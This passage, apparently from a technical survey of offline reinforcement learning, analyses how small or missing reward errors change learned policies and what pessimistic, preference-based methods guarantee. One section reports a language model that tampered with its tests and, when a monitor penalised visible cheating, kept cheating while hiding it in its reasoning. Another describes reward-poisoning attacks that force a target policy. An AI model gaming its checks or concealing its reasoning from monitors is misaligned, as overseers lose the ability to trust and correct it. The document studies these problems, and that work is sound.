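where d^π̂ is again the share of discounted time that the trained policy spends on each pair. If the policy spends 5% of its time taking actions that are 0.02 worse than the best, and γ = 0.99, the regret is 100 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1.

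*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) explains that a small action gap makes a wrong choice more likely but reduces the return lost by making it. *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that if all gaps exceed some fixed positive amount, the regret from estimating values on a finite dataset falls exponentially as the dataset grows, because the estimates only need to rank the actions correctly. A systematic error in r̂ doesn't shrink with more data, so the guarantee then applies to the best policy under r̂ rather than the best policy under r.

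Experiments on video games show how much a policy can change without visibly affecting its performance. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, trained agents on Atari games with DQN-type algorithms, which learn a value for each action and take the highest-valued one. A single network update changed the highest-valued action in about 10% of states. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates this would take, the median answer was 1,000. Late in training, when scores had stopped changing, each update still changed the action in about 5% of states. Changes were less frequent where action gaps were larger.

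These changes came from network updates, not reward errors, so they show only that actions can change often without affecting the return. The agents also learned online, where Schaul and colleagues found that the changes helped exploration. Offline training doesn't benefit in this way, but the changes would probably still occur, since they continued when the experimenters fixed the data distribution partway through training. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) treats them as a problem because unintended changes in values and in the policy affect each other and bias later updates.

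Some algorithms are designed to widen the action gaps. In the experiments of *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015), this considerably improved policies based on approximate values, although *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (2022) points out that it can slow the convergence of the values. Wider gaps help against errors in estimating the values for a given reward, but not against errors in the reward itself, because the algorithm then widens the gap in favour of whichever action has the highest value under r̂.

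If r̂ is within ε of r everywhere, the resulting loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). In the two-state environment, the error of 0.05 makes the agent move once, for a loss of 1. An error of 0.5 is needed to make moving at every step look best, and that policy loses the full 10. Both losses equal the limit. A larger loss requires an error that is small on average but large for a few actions, as in the earlier three-action example, or a learned reward that omits something important.

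Suppose a delivery robot can reach a door by a path or across a flower bed, and both routes take equally long. The true reward is 1 for the delivery, minus 0.8 for crushed flowers. The labellers never saw a flower bed, so r̂ rewards only the delivery. The two routes tie under r̂, and the robot happens to take the path. Retraining the reward model then shifts its scores by 0.001 in favour of the flower bed. The robot switches routes, and its true return drops from 1 to 0.2.

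The two learned rewards differ from each other by only 0.001, but both differ from the true reward by about 0.8 on the flower bed, which is why the drop is so large. That error was there before the retraining, and the robot had avoided its consequences by luck. Comparing successive versions of a reward model therefore reveals little about the risk, because the versions can agree closely and still share a serious omission.

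Xu gives a formal result for rewards with such omissions, where the true reward is the training reward plus a missing part. Suppose a policy is optimal for the training reward and reaches a state where another action is also optimal for the training reward but does better on the missing part. The policy is then strictly suboptimal for the true reward, because switching to that action would improve the missing part without reducing the training reward. The result doesn't give the size of the loss. It also involves no perturbation, so an incomplete reward can lead to a suboptimal policy even if the reward never changes.

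### Smoothing the choice

Regularization removes the jumps by making the policy trade reward against staying close to a reference policy μ. In behaviour regularization, μ is the behaviour policy. At each step the agent receives

r̂(s, a) − β log[ π(a|s)/μ(a|s) ],

where β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Entropy regularization, which rewards randomness, is equivalent to using a uniform μ. The best regularized policy has the form

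π(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Z(s),

where Q now includes the later penalties and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two actions with nearly equal values get nearly the same boost over their reference probabilities, so a small change in value no longer produces a jump.

The size of the change follows in three steps. The regularized values still move by at most ε/(1 − γ), by the same argument as before. This changes Q/β by at most ε/(β(1 − γ)). It also changes log Z(s) by at most that amount, since Z(s) is a sum in which no term's logarithm changes by more. The log-probability of any action therefore changes by at most

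2ε / (β(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.99, β = 1 and ε = 0.001, no log-probability changes by more than 0.2, so no probability changes by more than a factor of about 1.22. With β = 0.1, the factor can reach about 7.4. For entropy regularization, Xu proves a matching limit of ε/(2β(1 − γ)) on the total variation distance, which is 0.05 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

The drawback of this smoothness is that the regularized policy sometimes takes an action with a lower estimated value. For a single choice between two actions with a uniform reference, the loss is g/(1 + exp(g/β)), where g is the action gap. The loss is small when the gap is much larger than β, because the policy almost always chooses the better action, and when the gap is much smaller than β, because the two actions are almost equally good. It is greatest when the gap is about 1.28β. The table shows how the policy changes when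 the value of one of two tied actions rises by 0.01, along with the greatest loss for any gap.

| β | Probability of the favoured action | Greatest loss for any gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.028 |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | 0.0028 |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | 0.00028 |

The losses from regularization add up over many steps. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that the regularized optimum may not be optimal for the original reward. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (2026) cites a bound by Geist and colleagues, under which the total loss is at most β/(1 − γ) times the difference between the regularizer's largest and smallest possible values. For entropy with four actions, that difference is log 4, or about 1.39. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.1, the bound is about 14, in a task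 whose returns may range from 0 to 100.

The return lost to behaviour regularization depends on how often the behaviour policy takes the best action. The regularized policy maximizes return minus a penalty, so its return can fall below that of π* by at most the penalty π* would incur. If the behaviour policy takes the best action with probability 0.1 in every state, that penalty is β log 10 per step, which adds up to about 23 with the same γ and β. If the behaviour policy never takes the best action in some state, the penalty is infinite and the regularized policy can't take that action either.

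In the flower-bed example, regularization changes how the robot breaks the tie. With entropy regularization, it crosses the flower bed half the time and loses 0.4 on average. With behaviour regularization, if 2% of the recorded deliveries crossed the flower bed, the robot crosses it about 2% of the time and loses 0.016 on average. With β = 0.1, the retrained reward raises this share only to about 2.02%, and r̂ would have to overrate the flower bed by about 0.39 for the robot to choose it half the time. But if 98% of the recorded deliveries had crossed the flower bed, the same penalty would make the robot cross it about 98% of the time. Regularization makes the policy less sensitive to changes in r̂, but its performance then depends more on the quality of the reference policy.

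Regularization can also be read as protection against wrong rewards. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved that the best regularized policy is also a best policy when an adversary chooses the worst reward. The regularizer determines which rewards the adversary can choose and the penalty for each choice. This protection helps to the extent that real reward errors resemble the adversary's choices, and a missing penalty for crushed flowers may not resemble them.

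### Xu's evidence from language models

Xu developed the theory mainly to explain the behaviour of language models trained online with reinforcement learning. For these models, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). When the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, all texts that reach the correct answer earn the same reward, so ties should be extremely common. Xu uses the theory to reinterpret several published experiments.

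In one experiment, OpenAI researchers trained a model on programming tasks with a grader that checked only whether the code passed its tests. The model learned to tamper with the tests, and its rate of attempted cheating approached 80%. It didn't learn to cheat when the grader also penalized tampering. In another experiment, Tingchen Fu and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-7B for correct answers raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 13.59% to 28.39% but lowered the share of answers that met all of the user's instructions from 15.95% to 10.48%. Both results fit the theorem on incomplete rewards, but the experiments don't test the policy cliff because neither made a small change to the reward.

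The argument that a small reward change can abruptly alter the chosen policy rests partly on a follow-up to the programming experiment. The researchers added a penalty whenever a monitor detected signs of cheating in the model's written reasoning. The model continued to cheat but stopped revealing it in its reasoning. Xu calls this the kind of abrupt shift that the theory predicts, but concedes that the size of the reward change is unknown. The penalty may well be a large change, which can alter the best policy even if no other policy was tied with it.

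Another example is a penalty on the length of a model's reasoning, which Xu describes as a tie-breaker. The penalty is 0.0003 for each token above or below a target length, so a deviation of 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, so the penalty can do more than break ties.

Xu also ran perturbation experiments on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that processes text and images, using separate reward models for safety, human values and general prompts. Two training runs differed only in what Xu calls a slight modification to the safety reward model, but the resulting models scored very differently on safety and values benchmarks. A third run left out about 200 ambiguous prompts, and its scores also differed considerably from those of the first.

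This is the most direct evidence in the paper, but it is weak. Xu gives neither the size of the modification nor results from repeated runs with the same reward. Without repeats, the differences could come from randomness in training, which Xu names as a common cause of variation between runs. The experiments also penalized moving away from a reference model, but the penalty coefficient β was only 0.001. Even for a single decision, the limit of ε/(2β) on the change in the policy is then 500ε, which reaches 1, the largest possible change, at an error of 0.002. The smoothing theorem therefore rules out almost nothing in these runs, and the theorem about exact jumps doesn't strictly apply to them. Xu acknowledges that the theory still lacks systematic empirical tests.

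### The smallest change that forces a policy

Sensitivity can also be measured from the other end, by choosing a policy and computing the smallest reward change that would make it optimal. Ma and colleagues studied this as a security problem, in which an attacker edits the recorded rewards so that the learner adopts a target policy π†. Their learner estimates the environment and the rewards from the data, then computes the best policy for those estimates. If each state-action pair appears once in the data, the attacker's problem is to choose r̂ and Q so as to

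minimize ‖r̂ − r‖

subject to

Q(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + γ E[ Q(s′, π†(s′)) ] for every s and a,

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + h for every s and every other action a.

The first constraint makes Q the value of taking action a and then following the target policy. The second makes the target action the best in every state by a margin h > 0. Because the target policy is known in advance, the constraints don't need the maximum over actions normally used to find a best policy, so they are all linear. The problem is convex, and standard software can find the smallest reward change.

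For any target policy, some reward function makes it optimal. For example, with h > 0, a reward of (1 − γ)h for every target action and −γh for every other action gives the target actions a value of h and the others a value of 0. The question is how far such a reward function is from the original.

Let Δ be the largest amount, over all states, by which the value of the best alternative exceeds that of the target action under the original reward, plus the margin h. Ma and colleagues proved that the smallest possible maximum change to the rewards lies between

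(1 − γ)Δ/2 and (1 + γ)Δ/2.

The lower limit follows from the action-gap condition. With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 1, the limits are 0.005 and 0.995, so the action values alone can leave the required reward change uncertain by a factor of almost 200. The regret bound sometimes gives a better lower limit. A policy with regret ρ can become optimal only if some reward changes by at least (1 − γ)ρ/2. In the two-state environment, where γ = 0.9, moving at every step has a regret of 10, which gives a limit of 0.5. This is exactly the change required to make moving tie with staying, whereas the action gap of 1 gives a limit of only 0.05.

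In their experiments, Ma and colleagues measured the total change as the square root of the sum of squared changes.

| Task | Change to the rewards | Size of the original rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with costly cells: take a different route to the goal | 2.64 | 21.61 |
| Grid with two goals: go to the farther goal | 0.38 | 11.09 |
| Simulated vehicle: stop at a different place | 0.73 | 112.94 |

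In the second grid, the farther goal had a higher reward but took more steps, each with a penalty of 1, so there was already a trade-off between the two goals before the attack. The vehicle's learner used 400 recorded steps, and the change amounts to about 0.04 per reward, compared with a typical reward size of about 5.6. The short horizon probably helped the attack. With γ = 0.9 and steps of a tenth of a second, the return depends mostly on the first second or so of driving, when the vehicle has little time to reach either destination.

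These figures are for the most damaging errors of a given size, since the attacker picks every change to favour the target policy. In the first grid, the attack raised rewards along the target route, lowered them along the original one, and made larger changes near the start. Systematic labelling mistakes, such as the labellers' preference for a leaning hopper, can also consistently favour one policy, whereas random mistakes rarely would and would partly cancel along a route.

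A developer could use the same calculation to find how much r̂ would have to change to make an unacceptable policy, such as one that drives across flower beds, optimal. If that change is smaller than the reward model's plausible error, the developer cannot rely on the reward model alone to rule out that policy. However, Ma and colleagues' method requires every state-action pair to appear in the data at least once, and their learner applies no pessimism. Offline datasets for robots omit most of these pairs, and for the omitted pairs the outcome depends on how the algorithm treats actions missing from the data.

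## What the dataset and the reward model must satisfy

Any guarantee for offline RL needs an assumption about which state-action pairs the dataset covers. An algorithm that simply maximizes the learned reward needs data on everything a policy might do. A pessimistic algorithm needs data only on the behaviour of one good policy, provided that its low estimates do not exceed the true values.

### Coverage of one policy and of all policies

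The coverage coefficient C(π) is the largest ratio of a state-action pair's share of the policy's time to its share of the dataset. It is never below 1, because both sets of shares add up to 1. A coefficient of 10 means that every pair's share of the dataset is at least a tenth of its share of the policy's time.

The earlier bound based on the average reward error contains both C(π*), for the best policy, and C(π̂), for the policy that training produces. Nobody knows π̂ in advance, so the only way to limit C(π̂) beforehand is to limit the coefficient of every policy. If none exceeds C_all, maximizing r̂ gives

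regret ≤ 2 C_all × (average error on the dataset) / (1 − γ).

This all-policy coverage is hard to achieve. Recordings of competent drivers, for example, will never cover a policy that drives into walls. In a one-step task with 50 actions, C_all is at least 50, because some action makes up at most a fiftieth of the data and some policy always takes that action. In the three-action example, the coefficients of A and B are about 1.7 and 2.5, but the rare action C raises C_all to 1,000.

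Single-policy coverage requires only that C(π*) be finite and preferably small, and for a pessimistic algorithm this can be enough.

### Why a lower estimate needs less coverage

Suppose the algorithm replaces r̂ with a lower estimate r_low that never exceeds the true reward for any state-action pair. Let J_low be the return under r_low, and let π̂ now be the policy that maximizes J_low. The regret again splits into three brackets:

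J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − J_low(π*)] + [J_low(π*) − J_low(π̂)] + [J_low(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is zero or negative because π̂ maximizes J_low. The last bracket is also zero or negative, because r_low can't overstate the return of any policy. With an ordinary learned reward, this last bracket causes most of the trouble, since optimization steers π̂ towards overrated actions. Here it drops out, leaving

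regret ≤ J(π*) − J_low(π*) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d^π* (r − r_low).

The right-hand side depends only on the pairs that π* visits. Suppose the algorithm knows a width w(s, a) such that r̂ is within w of r, and sets r_low = r̂ − w. Then r_low is at most 2w below the truth, so

regret ≤ 2 C(π*) × (average width on the dataset) / (1 − γ).

The argument works for any comparison policy, not just π*. So even if the dataset lacks the best policy's behaviour, the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy the dataset covers well.

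### The penalty in the three-action example

Suppose the dataset in the three-action example has 6,000 records of A, 3,990 of B and 10 of C. The learned rewards are again 0.8 for A, 0.7 for B and 1.0 for C, and the true reward for C is 0. A pessimistic algorithm subtracts a penalty of c/√n from the learned reward of an action with n records.

| Action | Records | Score with c = 0.5 | Score with c = 1 | Score with c = 3.2 |
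|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 0.794 | 0.787 | 0.759 |
| B | 3,990 | 0.692 | 0.684 | 0.649 |
| C | 10 | 0.842 | 0.684 | −0.012 |

With c = 0.5, the algorithm still selects C and loses 0.8, but with c = 1 it selects A. It switches at about c = 0.66, where 1.0 − c/√10 equals 0.8 − c/√6,000.

With c = 1, the score of C is still far above its true reward of 0, so it isn't a valid lower estimate and the guarantee doesn't apply. The algorithm selects A anyway, because the penalty is large enough to change the ranking. The score of C becomes a valid lower estimate only when c reaches √10, or about 3.16. With c = 3.2, the guarantee limits the regret to 0.8 − 0.759, or about 0.041, and the actual regret is zero.

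If the dataset grows to a million records in the same proportions and the reward model stays the same, every penalty shrinks to a tenth, so c must exceed 6.6 to rule out C. With c = 1, the algorithm now selects C, and the extra data has made the policy worse. A penalty of c/√n suits errors that average out over n records, such as noise in measured rewards or in the next state. But the errors in r̂ come from a separate and much smaller set of human answers, and running r̂ over more transitions doesn't correct them.

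### Pessimism about the reward

Pessimism about the reward therefore has to depend on the human answers. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start with the reward function that makes the recorded answers most probable. They then keep every candidate reward function whose log-likelihood falls short of the best by no more than a chosen slack. These functions form a confidence set, which contains the rewards that the answers have not ruled out. Each policy gets the score

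score(π) = minimum over r in the set of [ J(π; r) − J(μ_ref; r) ],

where J(π; r) is the return of π under r and μ_ref is a reference behaviour, usually that of the dataset. The algorithm picks the policy with the highest score. It subtracts the return of the reference because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

For example, suppose people compare A with B 10,000 times and choose A 52.5% of the time, which is what the Bradley–Terry model predicts for a reward difference of 0.1. They compare C with B only twice, and C wins both times, which has a probability of about 11% if the true rewards are 0 for C and 0.7 for B. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the best-fitting reward function puts C 1.0 above B and A only 0.1 above B, so maximizing it selects C.

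With a slack of 2, the confidence set also contains reward functions that put C 0.9 below B, because two answers are weak evidence. Every reward function in the set puts A above B, by between about 0.06 and 0.14. With B as the reference, the worst-case score is 0.06 for A, 0 for B and −0.9 or less for C, so the pessimistic algorithm selects A.

A million more recorded transitions containing C would not change these scores, because nobody has judged those transitions. They would only improve the estimate of the environment's dynamics after C. When the dynamics are unknown, Zhan and colleagues therefore build a second confidence set, of transition models that predict the recorded next states almost as well as the best one does. They score each policy by its value under the worst combination of reward function and transition model from the two sets. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement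 Learning* (2024) also uses separate confidence sets for reward and dynamics.

Finding the policy that does best under the worst-case reward is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues suggest a practical version that replaces the likelihood constraint with a penalty and updates the policy and the reward by gradient steps in opposite directions. Ordinary pessimistic algorithms such as CQL and IQL take the stored values of r̂ as exact and guard only against actions that are rare in the data, so they handle a reward based on thousands of answers the same way as one based on two.

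### Guarantees for comparing single actions

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, first study a one-step problem in which people compare two actions in the same state. They assume that the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a), where the weights θ and the features φ are bounded in size. They estimate θ by maximum likelihood and call the result θ̂.

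Comparisons determine θ only in the directions in which the compared actions differ. If φ_π denotes the average features of the actions that π takes, the pessimistic score is

score(π) = θ̂ · (φ_π − v) − width × ‖φ_π − v‖,

where v is a reference vector. The norm ‖·‖ is large in directions that the comparisons hardly tested. Apart from a small regularization term, the width is proportional to √((d + log(1/δ))/n) for n comparisons, where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails.

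The reference vector v serves the same purpose as μ_ref. Suppose two actions have the features (1, 1) and (1, 0). They differ only in the second feature, so no number of comparisons between them can determine the weight of the first. Without a reference vector, the penalty on the first action can grow without limit as the regularization shrinks. Setting v to (1, 0) cancels the shared feature and keeps the penalty finite. Zhu and colleagues recommend setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

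The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most a constant times width × ‖φ_π* − v‖. As in the general argument, only the best policy's features appear in this bound. It also proves that, for a given level of coverage, no algorithm can improve on a rate of √(d/n) by more than a constant factor in every such problem.

Maximum likelihood without pessimism has no such guarantee. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which maximum likelihood has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons n greater than one. The regret of the pessimistic version there falls in proportion to 1/√n. Maximum likelihood has a similar defect in the three-action example if people compare C at most twice. It then selects C about 11% of the time, for an expected regret of about 0.09, however often people compare A with B.

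The theorem shows that maximum likelihood can fail under single-policy coverage, not that it usually does. If the comparisons cover every direction well, θ̂ converges to the true weights and the penalty is unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues extend the pessimistic guarantee to comparisons of multi-step trajectories by summing the features along each trajectory.

### Guarantees for comparing whole trajectories

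Zhan and colleagues drop the assumption of a linear reward. Their main theorem allows any class of reward functions, including neural networks and rewards that depend on a whole trajectory τ. It makes three assumptions:

- The probability that a person prefers τ₁ to τ₀ is Φ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₀)), where Φ is a known increasing function. The Bradley–Terry model is one case.
- The class contains the true reward.
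- All rewards in the class lie between 0 and r_max.

With known dynamics and N comparisons, the trained policy's return then falls short of a comparison policy's by at most a constant times

C_r κ √(log(size of the reward class / δ) / N),

where "size" is a technical measure of how many distinct patterns of preference the class can produce. Achieving a regret of ε therefore takes a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε².

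The factor κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of Φ over the possible reward differences. Where the slope is small, the answers are almost always the same and give little information about the size of the difference. For Bradley–Terry, κ is about 5 when r_max = 1 and about 22,000 when r_max = 10. The number of comparisons the theorem requires grows with κ², so this increase in κ alone multiplies it by about 19 million. The bound can therefore require very many comparisons when trajectories are long, because their rewards can add up to large totals.

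The factor C_r measures coverage, meaning how badly a reward function can misjudge the comparison policy relative to the reference, given a typical error of 1 on the compared pairs. In the worst case, it equals the square root of a per-trajectory coefficient, the largest ratio between the probability of a trajectory under the policy and its probability in the data. This coefficient can be very large. If the behaviour policy chooses between two actions at random for 20 steps and the comparison policy always takes the first, the ratio is 2 at each step but 2²⁰, or about a million, for the whole trajectory. Restricting the class of reward functions can make C_r much smaller.

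Zhan and colleagues also prove that good coverage at every step is not always enough. In their counterexample, the state never changes, there are two actions, and only the last two steps matter. Half of the recorded trajectories take action 1 and then action 2 in those steps, and the other half take them in the opposite order. Both actions appear at both steps, so the per-step coefficient is only 2, but no recorded trajectory takes the same action at both. Suppose the true reward is either 1 for each use of action 1 or 1 for each use of action 2. Every recorded trajectory earns 1 in both cases, so people choose between them at random, and no number of comparisons reveals which reward is true. The best policy repeats the rewarded action and earns 2, but any single policy falls short of that by at least 1 on average over the two possible rewards.

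Comparing single actions avoids the problem of long trajectories. Zhan and colleagues analyse the case where people compare two actions in the same state by their long-run value Q*. The range of these value differences, which may be far smaller than the range of total rewards, determines κ. If all action gaps exceed a fixed amount, the required number of comparisons grows only with 1/ε, and the algorithm can take the highest-rated action. The data still has to cover the best policy's states and actions, and every alternative action has to appear in some comparisons. The judges also need to know how well each action would turn out if the agent acted perfectly afterwards, which is a demanding requirement.

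### When one label per trajectory is enough

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows that per-step coverage can be enough if the data comes from a single behaviour policy that chooses each action based only on the current state. Each recorded trajectory has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, but the dataset includes only one label per trajectory, a noisy number whose average is the trajectory's total reward.

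The OPAC algorithm resembles ATAC but treats the reward as another unknown. In each round, it searches for a reward function and a value function that together give the current policy a low score relative to the behaviour policy. It penalises reward functions whose step rewards don't add up to the recorded labels, and value functions that are inconsistent with the reward function. OPAC then shifts the policy towards actions with higher values. The final policy follows one policy, chosen at random from all rounds, for a whole episode.

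The proof depends on how errors add up along a trajectory. Let g(s, a) be the error in the fitted reward at one step, and let G be its sum over a trajectory. Labels on whole trajectories can limit only the average of G² over the data. Ren and Xie use a known inequality,

(average of G under π)² ≤ H C(π) × (average of G² under the behaviour policy),

where C(π) is the per-step coefficient. For 20 steps and a coefficient of 2, the multiplier is 40 instead of about a million.

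In Zhan and colleagues' counterexample, the errors of the two steps cancel on every recorded trajectory, so G² averages zero on the data even though G does not average zero under the best policy. A single behaviour policy that chose each action half the time would sometimes repeat an action, and the error would then show in the labels. But a mixture of two policies, each taking the two actions in a different order, produces the counterexample's data. Many benchmark datasets combine data from several policies, so Ren and Xie's guarantee does not automatically apply to them.

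With suitable function classes and enough rounds, OPAC's regret is at most of the order of

H² √(C(π*)/n),

apart from logarithmic factors. Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can improve the dependence on H or n. Their hard case has deterministic dynamics, two actions and a coverage coefficient of at most 2, so the cost comes from the labels alone. A regret of ε can take about H⁴/ε² trajectories, whereas the known lower limit with a reward at every step is about H³/ε². For 100-step episodes, that is 100 times as many trajectories, but each needs one label instead of 100, so the total number of labels is about the same if the lower limit is achievable.

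The preference theorem for OPAC replaces the numerical labels with Bradley–Terry comparisons between pairs of trajectories. This changes only the reward-fitting step, and the leading term of the bound is still H² √(C(π*)/n), multiplied by constants that depend on the comparison model over the range of possible returns. These constants probably reflect the same difficulty as κ, since comparisons with near-certain answers give little information about how much two returns differ, whichever algorithm uses them.

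Both results require the goal to be the sum of the step rewards. A task that consists of 30 choices between two actions and succeeds only if all 30 are correct doesn't meet this requirement. If the recorded choices are random, a success appears about once in a billion trajectories, and a failure doesn't show which choices were wrong. Ren and Xie prove that for goals of this kind, any algorithm may need more than 2²⁸ trajectories, or about 268 million, to bring the expected regret below 1/8, even when the per-step coefficient is at most 2.

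Some goals between these extremes can still be learned. Ren and Xie define one coefficient for how much information about the step rewards is preserved in the final outcome, and another for how much is preserved in the updates of the value function. If both coefficients are moderate and the goal has a suitable step-by-step structure, the required number of trajectories grows polynomially with H instead of exponentially.

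### If the reward class excludes the truth

The three papers assume that the class of candidate rewards contains the true one. Without this assumption, r_low may exceed r for some pairs, and the last bracket of the regret no longer drops out. The bound becomes

regret ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × [ Σ d^π* (r − r_low) + Σ d^π̂ (r_low − r) ].

The second sum depends on which states and actions the trained policy visits, so the coverage of π̂ matters again. If r_low exceeds the true reward by at most e anywhere, the guarantee still holds with an extra loss of at most e/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, this adds 1 to the bound.

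The excess can also be large. If the delivery robot's reward model receives only the robot's distance from the door, it cannot distinguish the path from the flower bed, and every function in the class gives the two routes the same reward. More answers shrink the confidence set, but no function in it penalizes crushing flowers, so pessimism about the reward gives no protection.

A wrong reward class removes the guarantee but doesn't necessarily ruin the policy, as Li and colleagues' good policies trained on negated rewards show.

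### If people's answers don't follow the model

Some departures from the Bradley–Terry model are harmless. If people's choices are twice as sensitive to differences in reward as the model assumes, the fitted reward is twice the true one.

Other departures from the Bradley–Terry model distort the sizes of reward differences. Suppose three outcomes have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and people choose the better of any two 73% of the time, however large the difference is. If all pairs appear equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit spaces the outcomes evenly, as if their rewards were 0, 1 and 2 up to scale and shift. Suppose the agent then chooses between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst. The gamble's expected reward is 1.2 on the true scale but 0.8 on the fitted scale, so the agent takes the certain outcome and loses 0.2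 in true expected reward. More comparisons shrink the confidence set around the wrong spacing. The fit still orders the three outcomes correctly, so the agent would choose well if each action led to a certain outcome.

Zhan and colleagues' theorem allows other functions Φ, but the algorithm has to know the right one, and no such function fits people who ignore the size of the difference. If people consistently judge by the wrong criterion, as labellers who prefer a leaning hopper do, their answers may still fit the model perfectly. The guarantee then holds for the reward the labellers applied and does not cover the true return of a policy that leans.

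### If nobody knows the right width

The theorems specify the amount of pessimism only up to unknown constants. Zhu and colleagues' width also depends on bounds on the weights and features, and Zhan and colleagues' slack depends on the size of the reward class, which is hard to calculate for a neural network. In OPAC, the best weight for the two penalties depends on C(π*), and therefore on the policy the algorithm is meant to find.

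The data may not be enough to choose the penalty strength c correctly. In the original three-action dataset, c has to exceed 0.66 to rule out C. Suppose a second dataset contains A only 10 times, B 3,990 times and C 6,000 times, and r̂ is exact for all three. Once c exceeds 0.33, the algorithm prefers B to A and gives up 0.1 in reward, so no single value of c works for both datasets. In both, a rare action has the highest learned reward, and it is impossible to tell that this reward is wrong in the first dataset and right in the second without knowing the true rewards.

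Too much pessimism usually does less harm than too little. Zhan and colleagues' algorithm subtracts the reference behaviour's return when it scores a policy, so the reference itself always scores 0 and the chosen policy scores at least 0. If the confidence set contains the true reward and the dynamics are known, the policy's true return is at least that of the reference, however wide the set is. Widening the set can eliminate the policy's improvement over the recorded behaviour, but a set so narrow that it excludes the true reward can leave the policy worse than that behaviour.

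## Why pessimistic training can succeed with a wrong reward

The guarantees so far require the learned reward to be close to the true one, or the true reward to be among the candidates. A reward of zero everywhere meets neither condition, yet Li and colleagues trained good policies on such rewards. They argue that pessimism makes an algorithm maximize the given reward while keeping the policy within the recorded data over the long run, a tendency they call the survival instinct. They also argue that some datasets have a positive data bias, meaning that every policy obtained this way also has a high true return. If both premises hold, training produces a good policy even from a wrong reward.

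### A grid world with a key and lava

Li and colleagues illustrate the argument on a 5-by-5 grid. The agent can move forward or turn left or right, and it has 20 steps to reach a key. The true reward is 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava, 0 for waiting at the key and −0.01 for any other step.

The dataset has 500 episodes but only two routes. In 100 episodes the agent takes the best route to the key, and in the other 400 it touches lava. Recording stopped when the agent touched lava, but continued to the last step if it was waiting at the key.

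Behaviour cloning takes the most common recorded action in each state. Where the two routes separate, 80% of the recorded actions lead to the lava, so the cloned policy goes there too and earns −1.19. The dataset includes every action on the way to the lava but doesn't show what to do after it.

The pessimistic algorithm in this experiment, PEVI, computes values backwards from the last step. It subtracts the count-based penalty described earlier, here β/√n, from the value of each recorded action. If the dataset never shows an action being taken in some state, PEVI gives that action a value below any return that the given reward allows. PEVI reached the key and earned the best possible return, 0.92, whether the recorded rewards were true, zero, random or negated.

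The negated reward is +1 for touching lava and −1 for reaching the key. Suppose β = 1 and the agent touches lava at its fifth step. With 15 steps left and no recorded continuation, PEVI assigns the next state a value of −17, so the lava route is worth about −16. The key route has a return of −0.92 under the negated reward. Each of its steps has at least 100 records, so the penalties total at most 2, and the route is worth at least −2.92. PEVI therefore chooses the key.

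This depends on where the recording stopped. If the lava episodes had continued for all 20 steps, both routes would stay within the data, and the negated reward would favour the lava. With a zero reward, the routes would differ only in the penalty β/√n, which would also favour the lava route because it has four times as many records.

The example doesn't show that imitation must fail, since cloning only the 100 full-length episodes would also reach the key.

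### Pessimism as a constraint

For environments in general, let c(s, a) be 1 if the pair (s, a) is missing from the data and 0 otherwise. The discounted number of steps that a policy spends outside the data is

X(π) = E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + … ].

Li and colleagues show that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem

maximize Ĵ(π) subject to X(π) = 0.

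The constraint covers the whole future, so even an action that is common in the data violates it if the action leads to a state with no recorded continuation, as on the lava route.

The algorithms don't contain this constraint explicitly. The proof relies on the dataset containing no rewards for missing state-action pairs. Changing r̂ only on those pairs leaves the dataset unchanged, so the trained policy is also unchanged. That policy must therefore do well under every reward that the guarantee allows. An algorithm is R-admissible if its policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data covers, under every reward that equals r̂ on the data and lies between −R and 1 elsewhere. A more pessimistic setting gives a larger R.

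One of these rewards is the Lagrange reward, r̂ − λc, which charges λ for every step outside the data. A policy's return under it is Ĵ(π) − λX(π). Let π† be the solution of the constrained problem, so that X(π†) = 0, and let π̂ be the trained policy. If the algorithm is admissible with R = λ + 1, then

Ĵ(π†) − [ Ĵ(π̂) − λX(π̂) ] ≤ e,

where e is an error that shrinks as the dataset grows. Since X(π̂) can't be negative, π̂ has a learned return within e of π†'s. Rearranging the inequality also gives

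λX(π̂) ≤ e + Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π†).

With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, any two returns differ by at most 200. If λ = 20,000 and e is negligible, the policy spends at most 0.01 discounted steps outside the data. This argument simplifies the proof but uses the same Lagrange reward.

Such strong pessimism requires more data. The bound on e for ATAC is proportional to R and inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of transitions, so if R doubles, keeping the same bound requires eight times as much data.

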